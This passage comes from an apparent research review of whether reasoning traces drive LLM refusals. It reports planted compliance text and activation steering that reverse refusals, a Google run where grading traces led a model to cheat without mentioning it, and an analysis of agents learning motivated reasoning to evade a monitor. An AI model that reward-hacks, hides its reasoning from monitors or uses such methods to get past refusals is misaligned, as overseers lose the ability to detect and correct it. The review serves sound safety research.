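The text of the traces was a poorer guide to the model's responses than its activations were. On one set of harmful requests, the activation probe scored 69, while GPT-4.1-nano scored 52 using the text. In one trace, the model called the task illegal and concluded that it should not help, but it then gave harmful instructions. Chan and colleagues caution that the link between activations and responses may be only a correlation.

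### Cutting the reasoning short or switching it off

Ri and colleagues also tested the trace more directly. They sampled eight traces for each request, cut them at every fifth of their length, and generated eight final responses from each cut. If q is the share of the eight responses that are refusals, then:

disagreement = 4 × q × (1 − q)

The score is 0 if all eight responses agree and 1 if they split evenly. One refusal among eight gives 0.44. After the first fifth of the trace, the average score was below 0.2 for every model, and it fell further when more of the trace was included. Ri and colleagues conclude that the early part of the trace sets the decision and the rest completes it.

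The measure can't fully support that conclusion, because it compares responses only with others from the same cut. A model that always complied after a fifth of its trace and always refused after the whole trace would score 0 at both points. A low score also doesn't mean that the first fifth is unimportant. If different openings led to different decisions, the trace would have a large influence, all of it early.

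Switching the reasoning off gives a clearer result. Ri and colleagues generated 32 responses to each request with reasoning and 32 without, then compared the majority decisions. Reasoning changed 3% to 30% of these decisions, depending on the model and the type of request. Three of the models complied more often with both harmful and harmless requests when they reasoned, while GPT-OSS refused more often. Ri and colleagues stress that reasoning did not make any model better at both refusing harmful requests and complying with harmless ones. In these tests, reasoning therefore influenced decisions without reliably improving them.

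The researchers then looked at places where the reasoning in a trace seems to change direction. Three language models labelled each sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of traces contained a switch from one side to the other. The researchers cut the trace off before and after each switch and generated 100 responses from each version.

Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect. About three quarters occurred when at least 95% of responses already went the same way. The switches that had a significant effect nearly always moved the decision in the direction the text implied. Some smaller effects probably went undetected, because with 100 responses on each side and a refusal rate near 50%, a shift has to reach about 14 percentage points to count as significant.

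### Replacing the reasoning

Replacing a trace shows what happens when it conflicts with the model's early inclination. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, created that conflict in a distilled R1 model with 8 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused. They pushed its activations towards compliance and varied which trace the model had when it responded:

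| Activations | Trace | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Original | 0% |
| Pushed towards compliance | Original | 39% |
| Pushed towards compliance | None | 70% |
| Pushed towards compliance | Rewritten under the push | 94% |
| Unchanged | Rewritten under the push | 48% |

The last row is the most direct evidence that the trace influences the answer. It uses the same request and network as the first row and changes only the trace, yet nearly half of the refusals disappear. The model's own reasoning also helped to sustain refusals, since the push reversed 39% of them with the original trace in place, compared with 70% without any trace.

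The exact figures are less certain because some of the reversals may be labelling errors. When Yang and colleagues checked their automatic classifier against people's labels for 50 responses, the two agreed on 86%. The researchers did not test which parts of a trace were responsible for the reversals. The experiment also can't show whether a cautious trace would make the model refuse requests it normally answers, because the model had refused every request at the start.

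These results are compatible with those of Ri and colleagues. A model can lean towards refusal before it writes anything, write a trace that supports refusal, and still comply if someone replaces that trace.

The effect varies between models. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, started the reasoning of five models with text that favoured compliance and let the models continue. They counted how many traces recognised the harm and turned away from it, and how many final answers were safe. These are the results on 313 harmful requests:

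| Model | Traces that turned away from the harm | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 8B | 89.1% → 52.1% | 99.4% → 97.4% |
| Distilled Qwen3-8B | 90.7% → 53.4% | 99.4% → 87.9% |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 49.8% → 39.3% | 53.0% → 50.2% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 65.8% → 32.9% | 61.0% → 53.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0% → 97.8% | 100% → 98.7% |

The planted opening changed Gemma's traces about as much as those of the distilled Qwen3-8B model, but the rate of safe answers fell by only 2 points for Gemma, compared with 11.5 for the distilled model. Gemma could evidently refuse without writing down why. The distilled model's refusals depended more on its trace, which fits the earlier comparisons, although the two models differ in many ways besides distillation. The planted opening mostly failed to redirect GPT-OSS's reasoning, so the test gives little evidence about whether its answers would have followed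 a different trace.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how often a trace and its answer differed on safety. Without planted text, the two differed in 26.2% of cases for the distilled 14-billion-parameter model and in none for GPT-OSS. The planted text raised the rate in nine of ten comparisons across two sets of requests. Zhou and colleagues blame reinforcement learning that rewards only the answer. That explanation doesn't fit their models very well, because three of the five learned to reason by distillation.

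Zhou and colleagues found that the model's activations for harmful and harmless requests differed more when it was about to answer than when it was about to reason. They take this as a sign that training concentrated safety in the answer. But the model has normally written its trace before it answers, so the reasoning itself may have increased the difference.

Their remedy rewards a safe answer together with reasoning that recognises the harm. In half of the training data, the trace starts with planted text that leads toward the wrong answer, and the model has to recover, which teaches it not to follow its own trace blindly. Giving the trace more influence over refusals is not always better, because when the decision depends on the trace, anyone who can write part of the trace can change the decision.

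### What safety training does to the trace's influence

Ri and colleagues repeated their tests on models that had gone through several kinds of safety training. Most of the methods made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. One of them, ThinkSafe, fine-tunes a model on safety traces that the model wrote itself. It cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 30.9%, but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 6.0% to 44.6%.

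The effect of training on the reasoning seemed to depend on where the traces came from. After training on a model's own traces, a probe could still detect the decision at the first token, and fewer changes of stance affected the response. After training on traces from elsewhere, the probe's score fell by 0.11, and the number of changes that affected the response stayed about the same. Neither kind of training reliably increased that number. The drop in the probe's score resembles distillation's effect in other studies. Both groups include methods based on fine-tuning, so the contrast between them isn't a comparison of fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

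*ThinkSafe* (2026) comes closer to testing whether the content of the training traces matters. It compares its own method with one that attaches the same fixed trace to every refusal, so the trace can't contain information about the request. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters trained with the fixed trace refused 83.6% of the harmless requests in a standard test. Traces that discuss the request may therefore help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, though the methods also differ in their training data and objectives.

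Learning to write safety reasoning doesn't guarantee that the reasoning controls the decision. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, applied OpenAI's recipe to small open models. Seven teacher models wrote reasoning traces based on safety rules. Six student models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters learned from these traces, first by fine-tuning and then with GRPO. Some teachers were smaller than the largest students. The students picked up the style of reasoning but still gave some harmful answers. When the researchers sampled eight responses to a request that a student had failed, often more than half were safe.

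When the student gave unsafe responses, its activations were closer to those of the original model, before safety training. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore selected whichever of the eight responses was least similar to the original model. On three sets of harmful requests, this lowered the rate of harmful answers by 28% to 35% after fine-tuning and by 22% to 48% after reinforcement learning. They conclude that the unsafe behaviour comes from the original model.

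That may mean the old behaviour bypasses the new reasoning. But each of the eight responses had its own trace, so the old behaviour could also have changed the reasoning, which then changed the answer. Giving the student a trace from one of its safe responses and resampling only the answer would distinguish these two explanations.

Safety training also seems to help least when a model has to reason to recognise that a request is harmful. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a distilled 7-billion-parameter model. Both refused every harmful request that the text stated outright, but they were less reliable when they had to piece together a harmful aim scattered across a long text. Training on mostly explicit requests gives a model little incentive to base refusals on its reasoning, because it can recognise those requests without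 any. This may explain the gap, but the models may also have failed to put the pieces together.

### Penalising what the trace says

Most of the evidence developers publish from their own training runs concerns disclosure, meaning whether a trace mentions what the model is doing. The clearest recent case is from Google. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model.

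According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with cheating became 61% rarer in the traces over the course of training, while features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheating that the trace did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

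If the amount of cheating also rose by 26%, every 100 cases at the start, 11 of them silent, would have become 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. The penalty changed what the model wrote much more than it changed the model's behaviour. Grading a reasoning trace can therefore make it a less reliable guide to the model's decisions, and Google cites this episode to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

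The episode provides less evidence about causal influence. The model could cheat without mentioning it, so the sentences that admitted to cheating were not necessary for the cheating, though the rest of the trace may have been. The model could have planned the same shortcut in more innocent words, in which case its solution would depend on the trace as much as before. It could also have moved the planning out of the trace. Google could test which happened by replacing the traces that don't mention cheating with traces from honest solutions and checking whether the model still cheats.

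When a model openly mentions a shortcut in its reasoning, that doesn't show that the reasoning influenced its answer. The mention may only describe a choice the model had already made, as it did in some of QwQ-32B's traces.

Leaving the trace ungraded removes this pressure but not every incentive to write misleading reasoning. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns a reward for completing a task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose that breaking the rule always completes the task, for a reward of 1, and that the monitor catches it 20% of the time, for a penalty of 2. Suppose also that an agent that obeys the rule completes the task 40% of the time:

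average reward for breaking the rule: 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6

average reward for obeying it: 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

If the agent acts on what it writes, a trace that argues the rule doesn't apply would then earn more reward on average than one that takes the rule seriously. Training would reinforce the argument even though nobody grades it. Baum calls this motivated reasoning. At first, the argument would strongly influence the decision. Once the agent had learned to break the rule whatever it wrote, the reward would stop favouring the argument, and any such arguments that remained would not affect the decision.
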